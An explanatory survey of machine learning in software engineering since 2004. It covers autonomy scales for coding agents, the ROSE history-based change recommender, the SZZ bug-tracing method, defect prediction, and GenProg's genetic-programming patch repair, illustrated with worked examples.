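# From change recommendations to autonomous programming agents: machine learning in software engineering since 2004

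## What is being automated, and how autonomy is graded

Software engineering is the work of building and maintaining programs. Most of it is changing existing code to remove faults, add features or adapt to new circumstances. Since 2004 researchers and companies have applied machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, and related search methods to a growing share of this work. *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2004) presented ROSE, a tool that used a project's history to suggest what else programmers should probably change. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) described a repair method, later named GenProg, that searches for a code change that removes a bug. Coding agents, which turn a whole bug report into a finished change, appeared from 2023, as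 did systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a scoring program to select among thousands of machine-written candidates.

These systems differ widely in how much work they do and which decisions they leave to people. Knowing what work could be handed over helps in comparing them, and a single small repair involves nearly all of it.

### The path of one code change

Suppose an online shop runs on a program that contains this function, written in the language Python:

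```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The function adds up a list of numbers and divides the total by the length of the list. If the list is empty, the function divides by zero and the program stops with an error. So the page that shows a customer's average order value crashes for a customer who has never bought anything.

The repair starts with a bug report, which describes in ordinary language what someone did, what she expected and what happened instead. The customer writes that her account page is broken. She doesn't know that a function named `average` exists, so a programmer has to locate the fault. He reproduces the crash on his own machine, reads the list of functions that were running when the program stopped, and traces the crash back to the division. That takes a minute here, but in a large program the crash may occur far from its cause, and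 finding the cause can take longer than fixing it.

Then he adds two lines that make the function return 0 when the list is empty. This involves a choice that the bug report left open, because an empty list has no average. The function could stop the crash by returning 0, a special "no value" marker, or an error message for the page to display. The right choice depends on what the shop wants a new customer to see and on what other parts of the program do with the number.

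The programmer works on a copy of the repository, which contains the project's files and their history. Version control software, usually Git, stores every past state of the files and records who changed what, when and with what explanation. A commit is one saved set of changes. A branch is a separate line of commits where the programmer can work without affecting the main version that everyone else uses.

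The next step is testing. A test suite is a set of automatic checks that a program must pass. Each check runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a check might confirm that the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The programmer adds a check that the average of an empty list is 0, so that the suite will catch the fault if it returns. A test suite covers only part of what a program should do. The shop's program passed its old suite on the day the customer's page crashed, because nobody had thought to test an empty list.

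The programmer now proposes his change to the rest of the team. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, he opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. This usually starts continuous integration, a service that rebuilds the program and runs the test suite on every proposed change. Another programmer then does the code review. She reads the changed lines, comments on them, and approves the change or asks for a different one. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, she can also see the description, the discussion, the commits, and the results of the automated tests and builds. A careful reviewer of this change would ask why 0.

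Merging makes the change part of the main version. The project's repository settings determine who decides on a merge. GitHub's *Pull requests documentation* describes a rule that requires approving reviews before a merge, and an automatic merge that happens once a change meets all requirements. A project that turns on automatic merging and requires no human approval has removed people from this step, whether a person or a program wrote the code. Release comes last and delivers the new version to users, so a mistake that earlier would have taken the team some time to fix now reaches customers.

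### Language models and coding agents

A language model is a large neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, including program code, to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It repeats this prediction to produce text of any length, and further training makes it follow instructions. On its own, it only takes in text and produces text. Given the `average` function and a description of the crash, it can write the two missing lines, but it can't open the file, insert them or run a test.

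A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands. The ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, sends it the task and a list of available tools. The model responds with a command, such as one to open a file or run the test suite. The scaffold executes the command and includes the output in the text the model receives for its next response. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is done or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) names four defining properties of such agents: memory that lasts across interactions, planning of tool use, revision of their own intermediate results, and the ability to hand a task to a human reviewer when necessary. Under this definition, a system can count as an autonomous coding agent even if a person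 reviews its work at the end.

### Scope and autonomy

Scope is how large a piece of work a system takes on, from one suggested location to a whole program. Autonomy is how much the system does before a person decides or checks. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, although people often refer to both at once, as when they call a tool "more advanced". For example, a script that raises a library's version number, waits for the tests and merges the result without human involvement is highly autonomous but has a tiny scope. An agent that writes an entire application has a large scope, but little autonomy if it must ask permission before saving each file.

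Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw a closely related distinction between autonomy and capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can set it independently of how well the agent performs. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended if its tasks are simple enough. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that has access only to a calculator and processes figures in the background all day without supervision.

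Scope is a separate quantity because it describes the task assigned to a system, not the system's skill or tools. A team can give the same agent a one-line fix or a new payment system, and in either case can choose how often the agent must stop and ask.

### What the published scales grade

The oldest scale still in use comes from engineering psychology, where Sheridan and Verplank devised ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar, 2018) reprints the levels and applies them to programming tools. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a set of options that the human may ignore, at level 3 it offers a restricted set, and at level 4 it recommends a single option, but the human still makes and carries out the decision. Level 5 is the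 first at which the computer acts, and it needs the human's approval. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the decision beforehand. At level 7 it acts and must report afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at levels 9 and 10 it decides whether to tell the human at all.

The ten levels cover only the part of a job in which a decision is made and carried out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes types of automation as well as levels. It divides a task into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. According to the abstract, the model provides a basis for deciding "which system functions should be automated and to what extent". In the shop's repair, continuous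 integration gathers information about a change without human help but, in most projects, has no part in choosing the fix. ROSE automatically gathers and analyses a project's history, but it automates the choice only at a low level because the programmer can ignore its list.

The single ten-level scale has nevertheless stayed in use longer. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) still maps its five levels to ranges on that scale. Critics object that such a scale assumes more automation always means less human control, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

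Feng and colleagues built a five-level scale for AI agents and named each level after the role left to the user. They hold the model, tools and working environment constant across levels, so only the division of work changes. The shop's bug can illustrate the differences.

- *Operator (L1).* The programmer plans the repair and calls on the agent for pieces of it. He has already settled on 0 when he asks for the line of code.
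- *Collaborator (L2).* Programmer and agent share a plan and both do parts of it. He can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment.
- *Consultant (L3).* The agent plans and works for long stretches and turns to the programmer for preferences and expert knowledge. It asks what a new customer should see.
- *Approver (L4).* The agent contacts him only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. It picks 0 and asks for a yes or no.
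- *Observer (L5).* The agent picks 0 and completes the change. He can read the log and can shut the whole thing down, and has no other means of control.

The step from L3 to L4 matters a good deal for code. A human answers a question at both levels, but at L4 the human is an approver who sees one finished proposal and may accept it without careful review. Feng and colleagues list this risk of "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of L4.

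Their proposal for measuring autonomy is less convincing than the levels. An evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then allow more user involvement each round until the success rate passes a threshold, and assign the level at which this happens. Under that procedure, an agent that never consults the user but fails hard tasks would miss L5, although by the definition it operates without user involvement. Harder tasks would also lower an agent's rating even if its design stayed the same. The choice of tasks therefore makes the rating depend on capability and scope, which the definition had excluded. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels without the test and uses them to sort a company's agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

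Neither the 2000 model nor the five user roles account for the size of the task. Several newer scales do, and they combine it with independence in a single set of levels. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) models its levels on those for self-driving cars. They go from typing by hand, through completion of the next few tokens, to generation of a complete block of code from a description, so what increases is mainly the amount of code. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares many such schemes, includes one whose first level is a single automated task, whose second is a range of tasks, and whose top level is all tasks without oversight. The version-number script has no obvious place on a scale like that.

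Other authors classify tools by more than their level of autonomy. Feldt and colleagues combine the ten levels with the point at which a tool is applied: to the development process (such as deciding which tests to run), to the product's source code, or to the software while it runs. They argue that risk rises along both dimensions because people have less time to step in, and they advise companies new to a technique to start low on both. *Augmenting software engineering with AI* (2024) records purpose, target and type of AI separately from the level of autonomy. Neither scheme measures the scope of a change, which can range from one character of source code to a million lines.

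*Soei* (2026) comes closest to everyday practice with agents. At its lowest level, an agent only suggests code and a person applies every change. At its third level, the agent edits without approval for each step and hands back the result, and the person reviews only what the system has marked as unverified or contested. At its highest level, the agent merges and deploys within a policy that people set and audit. A team would grant a level for one class of tasks based on measurements, and the system would withdraw it automatically if those measurements got worse, for example after a change of model. An agent could then merge spelling corrections on its own while a person approved each of its edits to the payment code.

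### One bug, four kinds of tool

The table shows what four kinds of system would do with the crash on an empty list.

| System | Input | Output | Who starts the work | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-based recommender | The function just edited, and the project's version history | A ranked list of other places to change | The programmer, by editing `average` | The programmer, who follows or ignores each suggestion |
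| Repair tool | The source code, a failing test and the tests that already pass | A small patch that passes all the tests | A programmer who has a failing test | The test suite, then a programmer |
| Coding agent | The bug report, the repository, and tools to edit and run code | A pull request | A person who assigns the report, or a rule that assigns it | The agent's own test runs, continuous integration, then a reviewer if the project requires one |
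| Evolutionary coding agent | Instructions, a starting program and a scoring program | The best-scoring program found | A person who supplies all three inputs | The scoring program for every candidate, a person for the winner |

The recommender has no information about the crash. It acts only after the programmer has chosen 0 and edited `average`. It might then list the account page and a help text that explains the figure, because people changed these together with the function in the past. A link inferred from such joint changes is called an evolutionary coupling.

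A repair tool needs someone to have written a failing test with the expected answer. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) looks for fixes in the program's own code, on the assumption that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly in another. If the shop's `median` function begins by returning 0 for an empty list, the tool can copy that check into `average`. The copied line works only if both functions call their list `numbers`. The tool also needs the older tests, because a version of `average` that returned 0 for every list would pass the new one.

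The coding agent gets the customer's complaint but no failing test. It has to find the function and will probably write its own test, with an expected answer based on its guess about what the shop wants. If the test passes in continuous integration, that shows only that the code matches the guess. Unless the agent asked for clarification, the reviewer is the first person who can object to the guess.

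An evolutionary coding agent would be a poor fit for this bug. In AlphaEvolve, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, a language model alters the better programs in a population and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that a human programmer provides the instructions and the initial code. Because a program either crashes or doesn't, the scores would show no partial progress for the search to build on. The method would be more useful if the shop wanted `average` to run fast on lists of many millions of entries and the evaluator measured speed after confirming the answers. If the evaluator's test inputs left out an empty list, though, the winning program could still crash on one, as the original did.

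## Recommendations mined from a project's history, from 2004

The history-based recommender is the oldest of these four kinds of tool and does the least on its own. Zimmermann and colleagues built one, ROSE, at Saarland University. It ran inside the Eclipse programming environment and updated its suggestions while a programmer worked. The researchers compared these suggestions to Amazon's notice that customers who bought one book also bought certain others.

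### From file changes to rules

ROSE read histories from CVS, a version control system older than Git. CVS stored each file's history separately and did not record which files a programmer had submitted together, so ROSE had to reconstruct each joint submission, or transaction, which corresponds to a commit in Git. It put two successive changes into the same transaction if they had the same author and log message and were at most 200 seconds apart. The limit applied to the gap between successive changes, so a submission that took ten minutes could still be reconstructed as one transaction.

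ROSE then ignored any transaction that touched more than 30 entities (functions, variables, classes or files). A branch merge in CVS appeared in the history as one huge transaction containing every change made on that branch, most of them unrelated to each other.

CVS also did not record which functions had changed. It might record a change to line 8 of the file `animals.java`. ROSE parsed the file, found that lines 3 to 23 define a variable `COLORS` in the class `Cat`, and recorded a change to that variable, the class and the file. This let it recommend a particular function when other tools of the time could only recommend a file or a class.

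The recommendations come from association rules. A rule A ⇒ B means that programmers who changed everything in the set A usually changed B too. Two numbers describe how much evidence there is for a rule. If freq(X) is the number of transactions that contain every element of X, then

$$\text{support}(A \Rightarrow B) = \text{freq}(A \cup B)$$

$$\text{confidence}(A \Rightarrow B) = \frac{\text{freq}(A \cup B)}{\text{freq}(A)}$$

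The paper's example comes from Eclipse's own code. A programmer wants to add a new user preference and begins by adding an element to the array `fKeys[]`. If 8 earlier transactions changed `fKeys[]`, and 7 of those also changed both the function `initDefaults()` and the file `plugin.properties`, the rule from `fKeys[]` to these two items has a support of 7 and a confidence of 7/8, or 0.875. Support matters as well as confidence because a rule drawn from a single transaction can have a confidence of 1 and still be a coincidence.

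ROSE computed a separate rule for each suggested item and sorted the suggestions by confidence. `initDefaults()` came first with a confidence of 1.0, which makes sense because a new preference needs a default value.

The Apriori algorithm, the standard method for finding association rules, computes all rules above chosen thresholds in advance, which took several days for these histories. As the programmer worked, ROSE looked only for rules whose left side matched her changes so far. A query took about half a second even for a large project such as the compiler collection GCC, and ROSE could use new transactions immediately.

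This exact matching leaves fewer transactions to draw on as the programmer makes more changes. Suppose she follows the advice about `initDefaults()` and then edits `createGeneralPage()`, a function that builds a preferences window. Now only transactions that contain all three of her changes count, and the history has five. All five also changed `plugin.properties`, which moves to the top of the list, but every other suggestion is based on three transactions. After a few more edits, there may be no matching transactions left.

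### How often the suggestions were right

Zimmermann and colleagues tested ROSE on eight open-source projects, including Eclipse, GCC and the database PostgreSQL. For each project they set aside the most recent months for testing, 10,761 transactions in all. They gave ROSE each changed entity in a transaction in turn, as if a programmer had just edited it, and checked whether the suggestions matched the rest of the transaction. ROSE could learn only from earlier history and could make at most ten suggestions.

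If S is the set of suggestions and E is the set of changes that the programmer actually went on to make, the two main measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap E|}{|S|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap E|}{|E|}$$

Precision is the share of ROSE's suggestions that were correct, and recall is the share of the needed changes that it suggested. The averages over the eight projects were as follows.

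| Measure | Functions and variables | Whole files |
|---|---|---|
| Recall after one change | 15% | 26% |
| Precision after one change | 26% | 30% |
| Top three suggestions include a correct one | 64% | 70% |
| Recall when one change is missing | 4% | 7% |
| Precision when one change is missing | 50% | 66% |
| Complete transactions that set off a false alarm | 2% | 3% |

The figure 26% appears twice, with different meanings. In the abstract's statement that ROSE predicts 26% of further files, it is recall. Given one changed file, ROSE named about a quarter of the other files in the transaction. The other 26% is the precision for functions and variables, both on Eclipse and on average. About one in four of these suggestions was right, and ROSE found only 15% of the functions and variables it should have found.

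A precision of 26% understates how useful the suggestions are. If a change to A always leads to a change in one of B, C or D, listing all three gives a precision of only 33%, but a programmer who checks all three will always find the right one. The top-three figure of 64% is therefore a better guide to usefulness, though it should be read alongside how often ROSE suggests anything at all. In the longer version of 2005, Zimmermann and colleagues counted separately the queries for which ROSE had no suggestions. It made at least one suggestion in 66% of queries, and the top three included a correct location in 70% of those, so it gave a useful answer in a little under half of all queries.

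The last three rows of the table concern ROSE's second task, warning programmers who were about to submit an incomplete change. The researchers removed one entity from each real transaction and checked whether ROSE flagged the omission. To avoid annoying people, it warned only when support was at least 3 and confidence at least 0.9. It found 4% of the missing entities. When the researchers gave it complete transactions, it raised a false alarm on 2% of them. They concluded that programmers should take its warnings seriously.

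That conclusion depends on how often programmers forget something. Suppose they do so in 100 of every 1,000 commits. By the 2005 figures, ROSE would issue a warning for about 3 of those 100 and about 18 false alarms on the 900 complete commits, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Some of the transactions counted as complete may have lacked something, in which case a few of the false alarms were right. The 50% precision in the table comes from a test in which every transaction was incomplete.

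### What history shows and where it misleads

Program analysis, which works out from the code which parts call each other or share data, can find many links between functions, but it can't easily find links between code in different languages or links involving files that aren't programs. In the Python project, ROSE found that a function written in C and one written in Python had changed together 10 times, with a confidence of 0.91. In PostgreSQL, it found that whoever edited the manual pages for creating and deleting users also edited the pages for creating and deleting databases, because the pages had options and examples in common.

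Evolutionary coupling of this kind is common. *GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026) cites an earlier study of Apache projects in which 91% of the pairs that had evolved together had no static dependency, meaning no link visible in the code. Some of those pairs reflect real connections that program analysis misses, but others are probably accidents, and the percentage doesn't show how many are of each kind.

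The most obvious weakness is new code, which has no history to learn from. ROSE's recall for functions and variables was 28% on GCC, a mature project whose developers mostly maintained existing features, but only 8% on KOffice, an office suite that kept gaining new features. The 2005 version of ROSE partly addressed this by also learning from additions. When a programmer adds a new constant to a file, ROSE suggests changes based on what people did when they added other things to that file. Learning from additions raised average recall from 19% to 25% for transactions that added or deleted something, still below the 44% for transactions that changed only existing entities.

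A long history can also be a problem. On GCC, the suggestions got worse after release 3.0, apparently because ROSE had learned from a structure that no longer existed. ROSE also couldn't recognise a renamed function, so the function's history started over. Giving recent changes more weight improved recall on Eclipse from 0.24 to 0.28 (measured on queries with more than ten possible suggestions), but made almost no difference on GCC.

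Another problem is tangled commits, which bundle unrelated work. If the shop's programmer fixes `average` and corrects a spelling mistake on the delivery page in the same commit, the history will link the two. The limit of 30 entities removes the largest bundles but not small ones like this. Kitabayashi and Kobayashi describe two earlier remedies. In one, the programmer declares in the editor which task she is working on. In the other, the editor records when she touches each part of the program and treats edits made close together in time as more strongly linked. Both need information that an ordinary version history doesn't contain.

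ROSE learned what programmers did, whether or not it was a good idea, and this weakness is the hardest to detect. It would recommend copying a change by hand into five files if programmers had done so for years, and it would never suggest updating the manual if they had always forgotten to. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on competent programmers making more good changes than bad ones. They also had no evidence from real users, and a correct suggestion might tell an experienced programmer something she already knew or would have learned from the next test run.

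### Tracing a bug to the commit that caused it

One way to keep a recommendation tool from learning from faulty changes is to find out which past changes caused bugs. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) proposed a method for this, known as SZZ after the authors' initials. The method combines a version history with a bug database, where users report problems and developers record the outcomes.

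SZZ first identifies the commits that fixed bugs. Programmers often cite the bug number in the log message, as in "Fixed bug 53784", but some numbers don't refer to bugs, as in "Updated copyrights to 2004". SZZ therefore scores each possible link between a commit and a bug, using the wording of the message and facts from the bug database, such as whether the bug has the status "fixed" and whether it was assigned to the commit's author. It discards links with too little evidence.

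Next, SZZ takes the lines that the fix changed or deleted and uses the version control system to find who last changed each one before the fix. In the paper's example, a fix for bug 42233 altered three lines of a file. John had last changed one on 12 February 2003, Kate another on 23 May, and Mary the third on 10 June. A user had reported the bug on 3 April. Kate's and Mary's changes came after the report, so they can't have caused the bug, and John's becomes the candidate. Kate's or Mary's change would still count as a cause of trouble if it led to another bug, or if it was an attempted fix that someone had to correct.

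On Eclipse and the Mozilla browser project, Śliwerski and colleagues found that transactions that led to later fixes were almost three times as large, on average, as the rest. In Eclipse, changes that fixed a bug were also about three times as likely as other changes to need a later fix (23.7% against 8.1%). In Mozilla the difference was much smaller. The paper's subtitle, "On Fridays", refers to a weaker result in Eclipse, where 12.2% of Friday's changes led to a fix, compared with 12.1% of Thursday's and 11.4% overall.

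SZZ linked only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% of those in Mozilla to a transaction. It also fails on repairs like the one to `average`, where the programmer only added two lines. The fault had been there since the function was written, but the repair left no changed or deleted line to trace. SZZ can also trace a fault to the wrong change, because the last person to touch a line may only have changed its indentation.

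Even so, the method gave researchers many labelled examples without anyone having to read the code. A fix shows where a bug was. *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that the changes that introduced the bugs can also show what kinds of change tend to cause them.

### Predicting where bugs will be

A team can't test and review everything with equal care, so a list of the files most likely to contain bugs should help it decide where to look. According to *Retrospective* (2025), which looks back on an influential 2007 paper, bug predictors are never fully correct but can show where to use slower, more resource-intensive checks.

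Some predictors use properties of the code itself, such as its length or complexity. *Bug Prediction*, a textbook chapter from Delft, points out that these properties change little from one release to the next, so a model keeps flagging the same files. Others use the project's history. A typical measure is code churn, the amount of code added, changed and deleted over a period. The reasoning is that each edit is another chance to make a mistake, which fits the finding that large changes lead to more fixes.

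The evidence that evolutionary coupling predicts defects is mixed. Kitabayashi and Kobayashi list two studies in which files or functions with more co-change links had more defects, and two in which the number of co-changes was not a useful predictor. In one of the latter two, the number of revisions to a module predicted defects better.

*Predicting Faults from Cached History* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) presented FixCache, a program based on the assumption that faults come in bursts. Whenever someone fixed a bug, FixCache added its location to a list of suspicious places, along with code that had changed together with the faulty code and code that had been added recently. The method did not require an explanation of why a place was faulty.

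*An Exploration of Challenges Limiting Pragmatic Software Defect Prediction* (2012) counted more than 100 papers on defect prediction published in a decade and found that little of this work had reached practice. One reason it gave was that researchers seldom explained how to act on a prediction.

Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, deployed a bug predictor across Google and found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour. Peters (2013), in a review with the same title, describes the work that led to this result. The researchers first showed volunteers the output of two versions of FixCache and of the Rahman algorithm, a much simpler method that ranks files by how many closed bugs they have had. From talking to the volunteers, they concluded that a prediction should give the developer something to do, make its reasons obvious, and favour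 files causing trouble now. They then built an improved version of the Rahman algorithm that met the last two requirements but not the first.

Google later switched the predictor off. In *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015), a developer of the system explains why. He compares it to a compiler that warns you that your new code is probably buggy without showing where, and keeps warning you after you fix the bug because the file was buggy recently. Developers found this frustrating, and the warnings risked obscuring others that they could act on. Yet when developers judged the algorithm's results, it had done fairly well at identifying bad code. He thought it might work better without a human reader, for example by deciding which tests to run first. It would then have more autonomy and perhaps be more useful, without being more accurate.

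Other researchers predicted defects in units smaller than a file. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* argues that developers still have a lot of code to search when a whole file is flagged. It rates the risk of individual changes instead, so that developers can check a risky change while they still remember it. Researchers have also trained classifiers to look specifically for security flaws.

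Meta has since combined risk predictions for single changes with a specific request. Its predictor is a language model trained on the company's own code changes, and the risk score is the probability it assigns to the label "1", which marks a change that later causes an incident. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, published by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues in July 2026, reports a randomised trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For about half of them, the system assigned an extra reviewer. If the author then tried to merge without dealing with the risk, a dialogue box requested a reason, and the author could merge after giving one. The other half went through the usual review.

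Behaviour did change this time. Authors abandoned 13% more of their changes, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, while the time from publication to merging rose by only 0.45%. The trial didn't measure whether fewer bugs reached users. The drop in risk scores is weak evidence of that, because lowering the score was one way for an author to get rid of the dialogue box. Still, the comparison with Google supports the complaint of Google's developers, because a developer at Meta who got a warning also got the name of someone to ask.

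### Co-change recommenders after ROSE

Much of the later research on ROSE's original task dealt with the tool's exact matching, which gave programmers less advice the more they had edited. TARMAQ, which Rolfsnes and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses the past commits that share the most items with the current change, even if no commit contains every item in that change. A later technique adds indirect links, so if A has changed with B, and B with C, it can suggest C to someone who edits A.

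GitCF, the tool that Kitabayashi and Kobayashi presented in September 2026, compares whole commits. In the simplest version, each commit is a list of ones and zeros that records which items it changed, and the similarity between the current change Q and a past commit C is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$\text{sim}(Q, C) = \frac{v(Q) \cdot v(C)}{|v(Q)|\,|v(C)|}$$

Suppose a programmer has changed two files. A past commit that changed both of them and six others gets a similarity of 2/√(2 × 8), or 0.5. A commit that changed one of the two and one other file also scores 0.5, although ROSE would have ignored it. GitCF can also give more weight to heavily edited items and less to those that change often regardless of the task. It then does a second comparison using the text of log messages, code changes and linked bug reports.

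The text helps where co-change alone is too vague. In the database project HBase, a programmer raised the version number of the Thrift library in the main configuration file but forgot a second file that restricted the version. The main file had changed together with many other files over the years, so an existing technique ranked the forgotten file seventh. GitCF ranked it second, probably because the words "bump", "version" and "thrift" led it to earlier commits about the same library.

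Kitabayashi and Kobayashi also used a more realistic test than ROSE's. They collected 543 cases from 17 projects in which a programmer had actually left something out and a later commit supplied it. GitCF put a missing item among its first ten suggestions in 40% of cases, a clear improvement on the 32% for the best of three rule-based techniques, but in most cases its ten suggestions still didn't include anything the programmer had forgotten. The data doesn't include omissions that nobody corrected.

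Researchers are also still working on combining history with program analysis, which ROSE's developers had listed as future work. In *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript*, Tavakoli and Alimadadi (2026) compared suggestions from history with suggestions from observing a program while its tests ran. On ten applications, the two sets overlapped by only 22% even when the lists were long. Runtime analysis was generally more precise, but history found relevant functions that runtime analysis missed, and a combination of the two gave solid results across the projects. The comparison may be slightly biased against history, because the experts who decided which functions were relevant followed guidelines about dependencies in the code. *Caprese* (2026), a later description of the same tool, replaces ROSE's exact matching with a search for patterns that share only part of the current change.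 To reduce noise, Tavakoli and Alimadadi leave out commits that affect more than 30 files, a cut-off similar to the one ROSE used 22 years earlier.

Researchers have also applied co-change mining to coding agents. HAFixAgent gives an agent the repository's history to help it repair bugs. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) applies association rules to 10,679 merged pull requests for plugins that extend Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It examines whether updating one component of a plugin forces people to update the others, much the same question that ROSE addressed for `fKeys[]`.

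## Repair by searching for a patch that passes the tests, from 2009

A recommender such as ROSE can point to a function that probably needs changing, but a programmer still has to write the change. Program repair means automatically writing a code change meant to remove a bug. In 2009, Weimer and colleagues showed with GenProg that a tool could do this for ordinary C programs, using only their source code and some tests.

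### Evolving a patch

Genetic programming is a search method that imitates biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidate programs and gives each one a fitness score. Candidates with high scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Random changes (mutation) and swaps of parts between two parents (crossover) produce new candidates, and the cycle repeats until one is good enough or time runs out.

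Weimer and colleagues explain GenProg with a small C function that prints the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In Python it looks like this:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if a == 0:
        print(b)
    while b != 0:
        if a > b:
            a = a - b
        else:
            b = b - a
    print(a)
    exit()
```

If `a` is 0 and `b` is not, the function correctly prints `b`. It should then stop, but it enters the loop and subtracts 0 from `b` forever.

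GenProg needs at least one test that fails because of the bug and several that pass. Here the failing test is `gcd(0, 55)`, which should print 55 and finish. One passing test is `gcd(1071, 1029)`, which prints 21. The passing tests are GenProg's only information about what a repair must not break.

The first step is fault localisation, which narrows down where the bug might be. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. A statement that runs only in the failing test gets a weight of 1, and one that runs in both passing and failing tests gets a small weight, such as 0.01. Every other statement gets a weight of 0, and GenProg never changes it. In `gcd`, only `print(b)` has a weight of 1. When Weimer and colleagues left out the weighting, GenProg never repaired this function.

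GenProg then mutates statements at random, with a probability that depends on their weights. It is equally likely to delete a statement, insert a copy of another statement after it, or swap the two. The other statement can come from anywhere in the program, but GenProg doesn't write new ones. The mutation that repairs `gcd` copies `exit()` from the last line and inserts it after `print(b)`. At a mutation rate of 6%, and with about ten statements to choose from, that happens roughly once in 500 attempts.

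For crossover, GenProg cuts two candidates at the same random point and exchanges everything after the cut. If one parent has a useful change near the start and the other has one near the end, one of their children can get both.

The fitness score is a weighted count of the tests that a candidate passes. Weimer and colleagues used a weight of 1 for the tests that the original program passed and 10 for the one it failed:

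$$\text{fitness} = 1 \times (\text{old passing tests still passed}) + 10 \times (\text{failing tests now passed})$$

If there are five passing tests, none with `a` equal to 0, and one failing test, the highest possible score is 15.

| Change to `gcd` | Passing tests still passed | Passes `gcd(0, 55)` | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | No | 5 |
| Delete `print(b)` | 5 | No | 5 |
| Insert `exit()` after the whole `if` block | 0 | Yes | 10 |
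| Insert `exit()` inside the `if` block, after `print(b)` | 5 | Yes | 15 |

The candidate that scores 10 is useless because it stops without printing anything unless `a` is 0, but it gets twice the score of the original program. Without the five passing tests, it would have the highest possible score and the search would end.

GenProg discards candidates that fail to compile or that pass no tests, and it chooses parents from the rest, favouring those with high scores. Weimer and colleagues used a population of 40 and at most ten generations per search. On `gcd`, they found a repair in 54% of trials.

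A successful candidate usually also contains unnecessary changes, such as a copy of `a = a - b` after the new `exit()`, where it can never run. GenProg compares the candidate with the original program and removes every difference it can without making a test fail. For `gcd`, this leaves only the inserted `exit()`. In the 2009 experiments, trimming cut the average patch from 54 lines to 4.

The candidates should run in an isolated environment, because a program that removes one temporary file could in theory evolve into one that deletes every file on the machine.

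GenProg found patches for ten C programs totaling 63,000 lines, and a successful search took about three minutes on average. One of the programs, the web server nullhttpd, had a security flaw in its handling of POST requests, the kind a browser sends when someone submits a form. When the tests included a POST request that the server already handled correctly, GenProg removed the flaw and kept the feature. Without that test, it produced a server that answered every POST request with an error message.

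### Why random edits can work

Surprisingly, random edits can repair a program. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's developers, collects several explanations.

One is that the code needed for a repair often exists elsewhere in the same program, an idea researchers call the plastic surgery hypothesis. In nullhttpd, the faulty code used the length stated in a request without checking it, so an attacker could send a negative number. Another part of the server already checked that the length was greater than zero, and GenProg's patch sent the requests through that part instead. Most bugs are also small, so GenProg's usual patch of one or two lines is often enough.

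Several studies found that about 30% of random mutations to source code do no harm. A candidate can therefore pick up several edits and still work, which lets the search get further from the original program.

That percentage depends partly on how thoroughly the tests check the mutated program. Researchers who use random mutations to judge a test suite treat an undetected mutation as a possible sign of a missing test. Later evolutionary systems rely less on programs' tolerance of random mutations because a language model proposes their changes.

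### The 2012 study of 105 bugs

The early experiments used few programs, and the researchers had picked the bugs themselves. For *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues sought a fairer sample by searching the histories of eight open-source C programs for points where a program began to pass tests it had failed before. They found 105 bugs that people had considered worth fixing, in programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. Of the bugs, 44 were in PHP, the interpreter for a web programming language, and 24 were in the image library libtiff.

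Programs of this size required changes to GenProg. The 2009 version kept a complete copy of the program for every candidate, and for at least 36 of the bugs these copies would not have fitted in a rented computer's memory. The new version stored each candidate as a list of edits. It replaced the swap, which rarely helped, with an operation that overwrites one statement with a copy of another. It also copied only statements whose variables exist at the destination, so fewer than 10% of candidates failed to compile, down from 32%. To save time, it first scored candidates on a random tenth of the passing tests plus all the failing ones, which now counted double.

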